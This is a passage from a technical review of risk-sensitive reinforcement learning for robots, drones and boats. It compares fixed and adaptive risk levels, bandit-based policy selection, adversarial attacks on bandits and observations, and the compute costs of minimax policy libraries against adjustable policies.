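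| Check | Tang and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-evaluation | Skipped | Skipped; the spread of returns suggests a failure at α = 0.25 | Passed for one column, skipped the rest |
| Gap to specialists | Skipped | Reported as an average; mixed results by level | Passed, though a small loss is possible |
| Sample size | 100 runs per condition, too few to show a rate below 3% | 500 runs per setting, but no spread between training runs | Five training runs per model |
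| Untrained levels | Not needed inside the trained range | Not needed inside the trained range | Passed on matched scores, with an unexplained jump above 0.78 |
| Changed conditions, with completion | Left turn passed at α ≤ 0.3; merge failed at α ≤ 0.1 through refusal | Two runs per agent on a real robot, too few to judge | Skipped; no measure of helpfulness |

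## Setting and adapting the level in operation

A person can choose α before each deployment, or software can adjust it using measurements made during use. Two methods of automatic adjustment did slightly better than the best fixed level in their inventors' tests. When other researchers repeated those tests, the methods did about as well as a good fixed level, and sometimes worse. Automatic adjustment is attractive mainly because nobody has to know the best fixed level beforehand. Its main weakness is that the software can react only to dangers that show up in its measurements.

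### A level set by a person

Choi and colleagues point out that the end-users, insurers and designers of a navigation system are all averse to risk. But these groups bear different losses, so they would not all choose the same α. A sensible arrangement is for the designer to limit α to the levels that passed testing, and for whoever is accountable for accidents to choose a default from that range.

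Test results can guide the choice of default. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, tested a small simulated drone at five fixed levels in 100 random layouts with 12 obstacles each:

| Fixed level | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
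| α = 0.75 | 62% | 31% | 7% | 8.6 s |
| α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |

If flight time doesn't matter, the best default depends on how large the loss from a collision is relative to the value of a successful flight. When the loss is smaller than that value, α = 0.25 is the best of the five settings. When it is larger, α = 0.1 is better, and above about 3.5 times the value of a flight it is best not to fly at all. The setting α = 1 is never the best choice, since it has the fewest successes and the most collisions. With only 100 layouts, gaps of a few points between neighbouring levels could be due to chance.

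Changing the level only between runs is usually best. A change partway through a run can cause the time inconsistency described earlier, in which the policy abandons its plan. For example, a car that becomes more cautious halfway across a junction may stop in front of oncoming traffic. Software that loses contact with its operator should return to a tested default, not to the lowest available level, at which the system may refuse the task, as in the highway merge example.

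### Distance to the nearest obstacle

One of the simplest measurements, or signals, for setting α automatically is the distance to the nearest obstacle, which Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023), in *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used for a simulated boat. The boat had to cross a 50-metre square of water with obstacles and whirlpools, without a map and with a range sensor that reached 10 metres. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, the rule is

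$$\alpha=\min\left(\frac{d}{10},\,1\right)$$

The boat therefore maximizes its average return in open water, and uses α = 0.5 at 5 metres from an obstacle and α = 0.1 at 1 metre. Lin and colleagues trained the critic at α = 1 and applied the rule only after training. The table shows results from 500 layouts with eight whirlpools and ten obstacles. Most of the failures in the last column were presumably collisions.

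| Level | Reached the goal | Left the area | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| α = 0.25 | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| α = 0.5 | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| α = 0.75 | 78% | 7% | 15% |
| α = 1 | 76% | 3% | 21% |

The rule worked roughly as hoped. It had fewer of these other failures than α = 1, and it left the area less often than the cautious fixed levels did. At α = 0.25, the boat kept so far from obstacles that it often left the area. But the rule's lead over α = 0.75 is only about one standard error, and with fewer obstacles and whirlpools it led the best fixed levels by only one point, 95% to 94%.

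A rule based on distance doesn't account for currents. The boat measures its speed over the seabed, so it can detect a current only once the current is moving it.

### The spread of predicted returns

The critic's own predictions can also provide a signal. If the predicted returns spread far below the median, the run could go much worse than usual. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon built a method called ART-IQN on this idea. It measures the spread S as the average squared distance between the median and the quantiles below it:

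$$S=\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N/2}\Big(q\big(\tfrac{i}{N}\big)-q\big(\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

The critic computes S for the action that the drone has just chosen. After each step, the method takes the change in S since the previous step and shifts two internal weights by half of it, in opposite directions. It then calculates α from the two weights. Over a flight, the successive changes add up to the difference between the current S and the first one, so the whole procedure reduces to

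$$\alpha=0.1+\frac{0.9}{1+e^{\,c+S-S_0}}$$

where S₀ is the spread at the start of the flight and c depends on the starting weights. With c = −4, for example, α starts at 0.98. It falls to 0.55 when S has risen by 4, and to 0.12 when S has risen by 8.

This rule has two weaknesses. It compares the current danger with the danger at take-off, so a drone that starts in a dangerous spot takes that danger as its baseline and keeps α near 1 until the danger increases. S is also in squared units of reward, so doubling every reward would quadruple S and make the drone much more cautious, even though the best behaviour would be the same. The size of the shifts therefore needs tuning for each task, and the team acknowledges that it set this number by hand.

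In the simulated layouts with 12 obstacles, the adaptive drone reached the goal in 70% of flights and collided in 15%, both better than any fixed level in the earlier table. It took 11.8 seconds on average. The team also flew a real 27.5-gram drone 15 times each with the adaptive setting, α = 0.1 and α = 1. It had no collisions with the adaptive setting or α = 0.1, and five with α = 1. The adaptive flights were about 15% to 20% faster than those at α = 0.1.

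The real flights did not include a middle level such as 0.5, which would have been the strongest comparison. In simulation with six obstacles, α = 0.5 had a 73% success rate and an average time of 8.5 seconds, compared with 77% and 8.3 seconds for the adaptive drone. In a further test, every version of the drone got stuck inside a U-shaped obstacle. The team thinks training had rarely included that shape.

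### Novelty

A critic's predictions, including their spread, may be wrong in a situation unlike those in training. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Eimer and colleagues therefore make the system more cautious in unfamiliar states. They measure novelty by random network distillation, which uses two extra networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs in the states that the system visits. Its error is small in states it has practised on and larger in new ones. The method divides this error by its running average to get a novelty score u, and sets

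$$\alpha=e^{-u}$$

This gives α = 0.90 for a very familiar state with u = 0.1, 0.37 for a state of average novelty and 0.05 for a state three times as novel as average.

The paper uses a small grid world with lava and wind to argue that the best fixed level is unpredictable. The best α was 0.1 under one unfamiliar wind and 0.9 under another. But it compared about ten levels with 100 runs each, and chance alone could explain the result. Failure rates under the first wind ranged from 22% to 33%, with a mean of 27%. If all ten levels had a true failure rate of 27%, the lowest and highest observed rates would typically be about 20% and 34%. The left turn and highway merge described earlier are better evidence that different tasks need different levels.

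The main results come from simulated walking robots. On terrain with obstacles, robots trained with the adaptive method had a quarter as many falls as those trained risk-neutrally, and as few as a seventh as many as those trained at a fixed level. Average returns were similar, though the fixed levels α = 0.5 and α = 0.75 did slightly better than the adaptive method. On a four-legged robot whose friction and mass varied by up to 20%, the adaptive method's final return was at least 14% higher than any other setting's. On a one-legged robot, it only matched the best fixed level.

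Schubert and colleagues measured all this during training, when fewer falls are valuable if the policy is learning on a real machine. But the level appears to affect only the updates to the policy network, so a finished policy would not become more cautious when it met something new. To get that behaviour, an operator would have to feed the novelty score into a risk-conditioned policy, which the study did not try.

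Caution towards new states can also stop a system from learning. On the four-legged robot with constant friction and mass, the training runs with lower α did much worse than the others because the robot explored too little to discover how to walk.

The choice of rule also matters. With α = 1 − u instead of e^(−u), the four-legged robot hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps under varying conditions. The paper's explanation, that the exponential rule reacts more strongly to slight novelty, can't be right, because e^(−u) is never lower than 1 − u and the two are almost equal when u is small. A more likely cause is that 1 − u reaches zero at average novelty and is negative beyond it, which leaves no usable risk level in many states.

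*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) also adapts the level during learning. It trains several copies of the network and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty that more training could reduce. At each step, it picks the level that would have kept its risk-adjusted estimate of this uncertainty steadiest so far. In the drone simulator with 12 obstacles, the trained system reached the goal in 64% of runs, compared with 52% for α = 1, but collided slightly more often (28% against 25%).

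### Do the gains hold up?

Two later studies reran the distance rule or the spread rule as a baseline for their own methods. The table compares their success rates with the original ones under each study's hardest conditions.

| Test | Best fixed level | Adaptive level |
|---|---|---|
| Boat, distance rule, Lin and colleagues | 78% (α = 0.75) | 81% |
| Boat, distance rule, Zhang and colleagues | 73% (α = 1) | 74% |
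| Drone, spread rule, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon | 67% (α = 0.25) | 70% |
| Drone, spread rule, Wu and colleagues | 52% (α = 1) | 54% |
| Drone, spread rule, Zhang and colleagues | 70% (α = 0.5) | 69% |

Wu and colleagues found that the spread rule did slightly worse than α = 1 in easier layouts. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to the boat, the boat reached the goal in 65% of runs, 8 percentage points below its rate with α = 1.

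This comparison is not quite fair, for two reasons. Researchers promoting a new method have little reason to tune an old one carefully, and the spread rule needs tuning. Also, "the best fixed level" here means the level that turned out best in the test, which was different almost every time and which an operator would not have known in advance. The adaptive rules usually came within a few points of it without a search, which is useful when an operator can't test in realistic conditions first. An operator who can run such tests can expect little further gain from these rules.

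### Choosing a policy by trial and error

Software can also learn the right level from the results of earlier runs. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit did this for a four-legged robot with six separate policies, five trained at levels from 0.05 to 0.75 and an ordinary one that ignores risk. Each took about 15 minutes to train on a workstation with one graphics card, which simulated 2,048 robots at once, so all six would take about an hour and a half.

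They then tested the policies in eight simulated conditions that differed from training. The policy for α = 0.05 did best in four, including rough ground and delayed motor commands. The policy for α = 0.25 did best in two and the ordinary policy in the other two.

To choose among policies on the real robot, Zeng and Dixit used a multi-armed bandit algorithm, a standard way of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. It gives one policy control for a short trial, records the total reward and then picks the policy with the highest score:

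$$U_k=\bar x_k+\sqrt{\frac{2v_kL}{n_k}}+\frac{3RL}{n_k},\qquad L=\ln\frac{3Ke^2}{\delta}$$

Here x̄ₖ and vₖ are the mean and variance of policy k's returns so far, nₖ is its number of trials, and R is the range of possible returns. K is the number of policies, e is the current trial number (not the constant 2.718), and δ is a small error probability. The last two terms of the score are bonuses for uncertainty that shrink as a policy gets more trials, so the algorithm keeps testing a policy until it has good evidence that another is better.

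Suppose there are three policies, returns lie between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.1. After 500 trials L is about 17, and the scores might be as follows:

| Policy | Trials | Mean | Variance | Variance bonus | Bonus for few trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.340 | 0.888 |
| α = 0.25 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.058 | 0.255 | 0.963 |
| Ordinary | 150 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.117 | 0.340 | 1.057 |

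The policy for α = 0.25 has the highest mean return, but the algorithm tries the ordinary policy next because its returns vary more and it has had fewer trials.

The real robot settled on a policy much faster than this example suggests. Each trial lasted ten control steps, or a fifth of a second. After 5,000 steps (500 trials, or less than two minutes), the algorithm always chose the policy with the highest reward on flat ground and on a ramp. With full-size bonuses in the formula, it should still have been trying all three policies regularly. Zeng and Dixit may have set R smaller than the full range of returns, and anyone reusing the rule would probably need to do the same.

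The table shows how each of the three policies did when it alone controlled the real robot, in 15 trials per surface. The grass hid soft cones that could trip the robot.

| Policy | Ramp: success | Ramp: reward per second | Grass: success | Grass: reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
| Ordinary | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

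On grass, the algorithm stopped using the policy for α = 0.05, even though that policy fell least often. It split its choices between the other two, which earned more reward per second but fell more. This happened because the algorithm maximizes average return and doesn't account for how much the operator minds a fall, a limitation Zeng and Dixit acknowledge. Replacing each policy's mean with its CVaR would reflect the operator's preference but require many more trials.

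A bandit can also learn that a policy is unreliable only by letting it fail, as with the ordinary policy on the ramp. Such failures are acceptable for a small robot that can get up again, but not for a car. Because the bandit switches policies every fifth of a second, a stumble that begins under one policy may end as a fall under the next, and the bandit then attributes the fall to the wrong policy. The method also assumes that each policy's average return stays constant, so it may react slowly when the robot walks from pavement onto grass.

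### Acting on the worst of many weightings

Zhang and colleagues argue that training a policy with a constant level in each run doesn't prepare it for a level that changes.

For example, suppose a drone flies past a wall at α = 0.2. A critic trained with constant levels predicts the return as if the drone will stay at 0.2, fly slowly all the way and perhaps run out of time. But the rule will raise α again as soon as the drone passes the wall, so the prediction may make a detour look worse than it is.

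During training, PAIQN (preference-augmented implicit quantile networks) draws new random weights for the quantiles at each decision and picks the action with the best weighted average. The randomness weakens roughly as 5,000/t, where t is the number of training steps.

The strength of the random weights falls so fast that the policy can get little practice with changing preferences. If training lasts 3 million steps, as in the boat study whose settings PAIQN follows, more than 98% of actions in the first 5,000 steps are random regardless of the weights. The weights would decide only about 40 actions in that period, and by step 50,000 their strength is down to 0.1. Their effect on the critic's updates fades at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the effect of the random weights vanishes and that training approaches the ordinary risk-neutral solution. Their argument about moving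 levels may be right, but the method is a weak test of it.

After training, PAIQN does not use a signal to set α. For each action, it finds the weights that make the predicted return as low as possible, within a limit ρ on how far they may depart from equal weights:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{k=1}^{64}w_k\,q_k(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{k=1}^{64}w_k\ln(64\,w_k)\le\rho$$

The method then takes the action whose worst value is highest. This is the adversary with a limit on relative entropy discussed earlier, so ρ corresponds to entropic value-at-risk at α = e^(−ρ). Zhang and colleagues chose ρ = 0.005 for the boat, which gives α = 0.995. If returns follow a bell curve, this subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation from the average, about as much as CVaR does at α = 0.95, so the "worst case" is very mild. The team picked ρ from trial runs and then held it constant, so the method replaces choosing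 α with choosing ρ.

The table shows how often the boat reached its goal in the hardest condition, over 150 layouts.

| Rule in use | Ordinary training | PAIQN training |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 17% | 9% |
| α = 0.5 | 43% | 83% |
| α = 0.75 | 67% | 81% |
| α = 1 | 73% | 83% |
| Distance rule | 74% | 80% |
| Spread rule | 65% | 72% |
| Worst weighting | not tested | 87% |

The worst-weighting rule succeeded in 130 runs, against 124 for the same network at α = 1, but the difference could be chance. The change in training made a larger difference. However, the reported spread seems to be across sets of layouts, not across separately trained networks, so a single network that happened to train well could explain part of the gain. In the drone simulator, where ρ was only 0.0001, the rule's success rate was 84.3%, practically the same as the 84.0% at α = 1.

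The results at α = 0.25 show that a network trained at α = 1 can perform poorly when the level is turned down later. Lin and colleagues' network still reached the goal in 60% of runs at that level, but here the rate fell to 17% in the same kind of simulator, and PAIQN's training made it worse. The lowest safe level evidently depends on the individual network, so the operator has to test the network in use.

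### Hidden danger

Other signals besides distance can also miss a serious danger. Novelty is low at a busy junction that the system has seen thousands of times, and a bandit has no data on a disaster that has not yet happened. The spread of predicted returns is a more general signal, but the critic predicts those returns from sensor readings. If the readings are the same in calm water and in a strong current, the critic predicts the same mixture of outcomes for both. The resulting α is too low for the calm water and too high for the current.

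Memory can help because a policy could infer a current from several seconds of the boat drifting off course, even if no single reading reveals it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the spread rule does poorly among many obstacles because it uses only the latest observation.

The operator can also cap α wherever the sensors are known to be weak, for instance at 0.5 in unfamiliar water. In Lin and colleagues' tests this would have done little harm, since the boat reached the goal as often with α fixed at 0.5 as at 1. But in Zhang and colleagues' test of ordinary training, the same cap would have severely hurt performance.

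### A level that swings back and forth

An adaptive level can also affect the signal that sets it. The spread rule measures S for the chosen action, and a cautious action usually has a smaller spread. Suppose a drone at α = 0.98 chooses to fly fast past an obstacle, which raises S by 6. With c = −4, α drops to 0.21 and the drone slows down. Slowing down brings S back to its old value, so α returns to 0.98 and the drone speeds up again. It could repeat this cycle every two control steps, or five times a second.

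*Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) uses a simple measure of how much a level moves, which is the sum of its absolute changes:

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}|\alpha_t-\alpha_{t-1}|$$

The drone in the example would add almost 8 to this sum every second, while a single smooth fall in α from 1 to 0.2 adds only 0.8. An operator could log the sum and investigate any run where it is unusually high. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon describe the level over time for only one flight, which shows no such problem, as α fell after about two seconds and stayed low until about the eighth.

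Letting α fall immediately but rise only after the signal has stayed calm for a few seconds would prevent most of this swinging, but it would also make the system slower after every false alarm. Another option is to compute S for the same reference action at every step, so that slowing down does not by itself make the situation look safer.

### Adversaries who influence the signal

An adversary who controls the signal can control α without changing the policy, and might use this to make the system too cautious to be useful. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) examines such attacks on the planning software of self-driving cars. The attacker places harmless-looking objects near the road so that the planner makes an overly conservative decision and the car is badly delayed or never arrives. The paper notes that this can also happen without an attacker, as when a Waymo car got stuck in the middle of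 a road. With the distance rule, a few floating barrels could similarly keep a boat's α low.

An attacker could instead try to make the system too bold, either by using an obstacle that the range sensor doesn't detect or by altering the sensor readings so that a dangerous state looks familiar.

Bandits have a well-studied weakness of this sort. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) shows that an attacker who can alter the observed rewards can make a bandit choose a poor option in almost every trial. The total alteration needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so going from a thousand trials to a million roughly doubles it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) presents an attack on the family of algorithms that includes Zeng and Dixit's, for which the total alteration grows only with the square root of that logarithm. *Adversarial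 Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that every bandit algorithm whose average loss from wrong choices shrinks to zero over time can be attacked, including those built for hostile conditions, and describes defence as an open problem.

These are mathematical results about altered rewards, and none of the three papers reports an attack on a robot's risk level. To alter the reward on Zeng and Dixit's robot, an attacker would need access to the software or to the measurements used to compute the reward, such as the speed estimates from an external motion-capture system. Software that uses observed rewards to choose among policies trained for different adversary budgets would have the same weakness.

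A range of permitted levels that the software can't change limits the damage an attacker can do by taking over the signal that sets the level. If every level in the range passed its tests for the current conditions, the attacker can only move the system between behaviours that the operator has already accepted. The range has to exclude levels that are too cautious as well as levels that are too bold.

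## One adjustable policy or a minimax policy for each budget

An engineer who can specify the attack and its strength should usually train a minimax policy against it, because no fixed α corresponds to a limit on force or sensor error. A risk-conditioned policy makes more sense when the danger is ordinary bad luck, or when retraining for every budget is impractical. The evidence for this advice is indirect. No published study seems to compare a risk-conditioned policy with minimax policies retrained for each budget, on the same task and under the same attacks.

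### The nearest comparisons

Such a study would be simple to design. A team would choose five budgets for errors in a robot's observations, train a minimax policy for each, and train one risk-conditioned policy in the same simulator. The team would then attack every policy at every budget and compare the minimax policy trained for each budget with the risk-conditioned policy at its best risk setting for that budget.

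*Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes closest to this comparison. Its method, ExpectRL, makes the critic pessimistic by an adjustable amount, using expectiles, which are similar to quantiles. The paper compares it with M2TD3, a minimax method, on simulated robots in changed conditions. A version of ExpectRL that also trained on randomly varied physics had a better worst-case return than M2TD3 on 9 tasks and a worse one on 6. That split is close to what chance would give, so the two methods gave about the same protection. ExpectRL's average return was higher on all tasks but one. But ExpectRL fixes its pessimism during training, so each finished policy has only one level of caution.

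An engineer could also make the budget an input. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) does this for safety calculations in control theory. It computes the states from which a system can reach a target despite the worst disturbance, and it takes quantities such as wind strength as inputs so that an operator can update the result when those quantities change.

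*From Space to Time* (2025) describes almost the same choice for software that keeps a vehicle safe when disturbances vary from place to place. A designer can train K value functions, one for each disturbance bound, or a single function that takes the bound as an input. The paper criticizes both options because each function is computed as if the current bound will never change. A drone in still air could therefore take a path that ends in strong wind. Zhang and colleagues objected similarly to training with a constant risk level.

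The natural alternative to a risk-conditioned policy would be a policy that takes the budget as an input and is trained by reinforcement learning on random budgets. Published tests of such a policy are hard to find.

### Fixed, random and state-dependent attacks

Schott and colleagues tested training on random budgets, but without giving the policy the budget as an input. They started with a policy that could already control a simulated running cheetah, then trained copies of it further against attacks on its observations. Some copies faced a fixed attack strength, while others faced strengths drawn uniformly at random up to a maximum.

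Each fixed-strength copy did well against attacks of the strength it had trained on, but much worse against considerably weaker or stronger ones. The random-strength copies handled a wider range. A library of minimax policies therefore needs budgets spaced closely enough that every likely attack is near one of them.

A third group of copies did better than both. Here the strength of the attack depended on the robot's situation. The reasoning is that an agent on open ground can recover from almost complete loss of its sensors, but the same attack on a narrow bridge makes crossing impossible, and the agent learns nothing from it. Schott and colleagues therefore allow only attacks that satisfy

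$$Q_{\text{attack}}\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}+\kappa\,\big(Q_{\text{clean}}-Q_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

The three Q values are the best returns achievable from the current state and action under the chosen attack, under the worst allowed attack and under no attack. κ is the share of the gap between the worst-attack and no-attack returns that must remain achievable. The paper calls this share α, but it is not a risk level. If the no-attack return is 100 and the worst-attack return is 20, κ = 0.6 requires an attack to leave a return of at least 68 achievable.

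In practice, a critic takes the attack strength as an extra input and predicts the return for 40 candidate strengths, each three quarters of the one before. The method finds the largest candidate that satisfies the condition, using a slightly older copy of the policy in place of the best policy, which is unknown. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that candidate.

The value of κ also determines how much ordinary return the policy will give up to improve its worst-case return. Roughly, it chooses a safer action only if the gain in worst-case return is more than κ/(1 − κ) times the loss in ordinary return. This multiple is 1.5 at κ = 0.6 and 0.43 at κ = 0.3.

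After 30 million training steps, κ = 0.6 gave the best results. That policy earned more reward than the random-strength copies at every attack strength and without an attack. Values from 0.3 to 0.7 all performed well. The evidence comes from one robot, with three training runs per setting and attacks on observations only. The team also chose κ and the maximum strength from its own test results. Still, this policy covered a range of budgets without an adjustable input. An engineer should include one like it in any comparison, because a better choice of training attacks may remove much of the need for adjustment.

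### Beyond the training budget

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested single policies at several budgets. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under attack from ordinary recorded runs. It gives more weight to runs whose actions an attacked policy would be more likely to take, so it needs no second network or extra simulation. The table shows average returns under one family of learned attacks.

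| Robot | Training budget ε | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,781 | 4,644 | 4,575 | not tested | 4,119 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2,600 | 2,006 | 1,613 | 1,116 | not tested |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,627 | 3,190 | 1,936 | 910 | not tested |

Doubling the budget on Walker2d cut the return under attack by 71%. Advis still beat the two methods it was compared with at every budget, so the drop is a weakness of fixed-budget training in general. The result may differ for other kinds of attack. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trained a model against an adversary that falsifies rewards. With a training budget of 1, the model kept some of its robustness at budgets of 3 and 5.

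Protection also lowers scores in ordinary conditions, and Andam and colleagues measured this effect in their other 2026 paper. On Walker2d, a method called WocaR-RL scored 6,403 without an attack but only 185 under the strongest one. Their own method, RaC-Radial (RaC stands for "robustness as a constraint"), scored 5,585 and 4,644. If every attack is the strongest one, WocaR-RL has the higher average as long as attacks occur in fewer than about 15% of runs. An operator who always knew when an attack was coming could use WocaR-RL in safe periods and score about 15% higher there than with RaC-Radial, which is roughly the most any adjustable system could gain on this task.

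RaC has its own caution setting, a tolerance for the share of the return that the policy may lose under attack. The table shows returns under attack for two versions of the method at three tolerances.

| Robot and version | 10% tolerance | 20% tolerance | 50% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
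| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

The tightest tolerance was best only on Walker2d, and by less than the spread between runs. With RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah it was a disaster.

A policy's loss under attack can also exceed the tolerance it was trained with. The RaC-SA policy for Hopper was trained with a tolerance of 20%, but the strongest attack reduced its return from 2,276 to 1,074, a loss of 53%. RaC limits an estimate of the loss, and Andam and colleagues leave some terms out of that estimate to keep training stable. They acknowledge that the true loss can then exceed the limit. So a developer has to test this kind of robustness setting as carefully as a risk level.

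### A small set of policies

A library does not need one policy for every budget. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, build a small set of policies that are good against different attacks and choose among them during use. They call the policies non-dominated, meaning that no mixture of the others does at least as well against every attack. Training goes as follows:

1. Train a first policy in the usual way.
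2. Train a new policy together with an attacker. The attacker looks for attacks under which the new policy beats the best stored one by as much as possible.
3. Add the new policy to the set.
4. Repeat until the improvement is small or the set has reached its planned size.

The attacker in step 2 looks for situations that the existing set handles badly, rather than trying to do the most damage. These situations may involve weak attacks or none.

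In the main tests, the set had five policies, all trained for the same ε. The table compares this set with an earlier version of WocaR. The attack columns show the lowest average return under any of four kinds of attack.

| Robot | Set of five: no attack | WocaR: no attack | Set of five: attacked | WocaR: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 | 3,616 | 2,526 | 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 6,319 | 4,156 | 5,803 | 2,722 |
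| HalfCheetah | 7,095 | 6,032 | 4,411 | 4,269 |
| Ant | 5,769 | 5,596 | 4,312 | 3,164 |

The set did better without attacks, as intended, and, more surprisingly, also under the strongest ones. Liu, Deng and colleagues suspect that minimax training often gets stuck at a poor solution. They trained each method 21 times and reported the median policy. When they instead compared the best of the 21 under the attack they consider strongest, WocaR scored higher on Hopper (3,284 against 3,057) and slightly higher on HalfCheetah. Some of the set's advantage therefore comes from more reliable training, and a developer could get part of that advantage by training several minimax policies and keeping the best.

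One of the paper's tables gives a median of 4,239 for the set on Walker2d under that attack, but the main results give 5,803. The lower figure and its spread are identical to those of WocaR's best result in the same table, so it is probably a copying error. The Ant results have the same problem. Even if the lower figures were correct, the set's median would still be higher than WocaR's on both robots.

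The tests at several values of ε used only random noise, a mild form of attack, so they do not show how the set would respond to a strong attacker with a larger budget than the one in training. The set did better than two minimax methods at nearly every value of ε, though on Hopper all three were almost equal at the largest value.

During use, a bandit algorithm gives each policy a weight, picks one at random for each run, and raises the weights of policies that earn high returns. It found the best policy within 800 runs against attackers that didn't change. It also did better than fixed policies when attacks started and stopped. The theory limits the average amount by which K policies chosen this way fall short of the best of them over N runs:

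$$\text{average shortfall}\ \le\ 2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{N}}$$

H is the number of steps in a run, and also the largest possible return if each step earns at most 1. With five policies and 800 runs, the limit is 20% of the largest possible return. Lowering it to 5% takes about 13,000 runs. That many runs may be acceptable for a recommendation system, but not for a vehicle that one bad choice can wreck.

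Three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods, and seven did better than five. Liu, Deng and colleagues also prove that some problems with H steps need at least 2^H policies to come within 0.25 of the best return. With ten steps, that is 1,024 policies, but the largest possible return is 10, so a smaller set might lose as little as 2.5% of it.

*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how quickly extra policies help. An actuator has an unknown amount of slip p between 0 and 1, and a calibration c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². With the single calibration 1/2, the success rate can fall short of the best available by up to 1/4. Keeping three calibrations, at 0, 1/2 and 1, reduces the largest shortfall to 1/16, and keeping five evenly spaced ones reduces it to 1/64. Placement also matters, because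 two calibrations at 1/4 and 3/4 would also achieve 1/16. These figures assume that the operator knows which calibration to use.

To build such a set for a larger problem, Engelen and colleagues divide the possible conditions into cells and compute a policy for each cell. They then test every policy in every cell, group policies with similar strengths and weaknesses, and keep one from each group.

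### What the options cost

For small simulated robots, testing costs far more than training. The two 2026 papers by Andam and colleagues report these times for 2 million training steps on HalfCheetah:

| Method | One policy | Five budgets |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no protection | 1.18 hours | not applicable |
| Advis | 0.87 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Advis, batches of similar size to the others | 1.67 hours | 8.4 hours |
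| RaC-SA | 2.50 hours | 12.5 hours |
| PA-ATLA, which trains an adversary | 4.57 hours | 22.9 hours |

Advis beats even plain PPO in the second row because it ran five simulators at once, while the other methods ran two.

To test one policy, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against it, which took 1,382 CPU-hours. They needed so many because attacker settings that work well against one policy often fail against another. Adjustable policies therefore take a lot of compute to test, because each α needs its own attackers.

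Let T be the cost of training one minimax policy, K the number of budgets and V the cost of a full test of one policy at one budget. Separate policies then cost KT + KV. A risk-conditioned policy costs mT + S + KV, where m is the length of its training relative to one minimax run. S is the cost of a quick screening to find the best α for each budget. The adjustable policy is cheaper when

$$(K-m)\,T > S$$

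The earlier example, a sweep over five budgets and six risk levels, has 30 combinations. In their preliminary tests, Andam and colleagues used 40 attackers of a kind that takes about 0.4 CPU-hours each. Screening all 30 combinations this way would take about 480 CPU-hours. Suppose the adjustable policy needs twice the training of one minimax policy (m = 2), and each hour of training counts as one CPU-hour. If a minimax policy takes 2.5 hours to train, the adjustable policy saves 7.5 CPU-hours of training but adds 480 CPU-hours of testing. Both options also need five full tests, or about 6,900 CPU-hours. The adjustable policy uses less compute overall only if training one minimax policy takes more than about 160 CPU-hours.

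Counting tuning time narrows the gap but does not close it. The search for good settings for SA-Reg, the method that RaC-SA builds on, covered at least 24 combinations at 2.19 hours each. Repeating it for five budgets would take about 263 hours, and doing it once for an adjustable policy with m = 2 would take about 105. The adjustable policy would therefore save about 158 hours of tuning, which is still much less than the time screening takes.

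Building a non-dominated set of policies takes more training than one adjustable policy but less than a separate minimax policy for each budget. Each policy after the first starts from the previous one and trains for half as long as the first, so five policies take as many steps as three trained separately. Liu, Deng and colleagues put the total running time at about twice that of earlier robust methods.

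The tradeoff is very different for a large language model, because training is so expensive that saving several runs would easily pay for more testing, provided that one network can cover the range of budgets.

At the other extreme, Zeng and Dixit's walking policies each trained in about 15 minutes. Training an adversary too would roughly double that time, so policies for five budgets would take about two and a half hours. At that speed, an engineer can wait until the conditions are known and then train a policy for the budget those conditions require.

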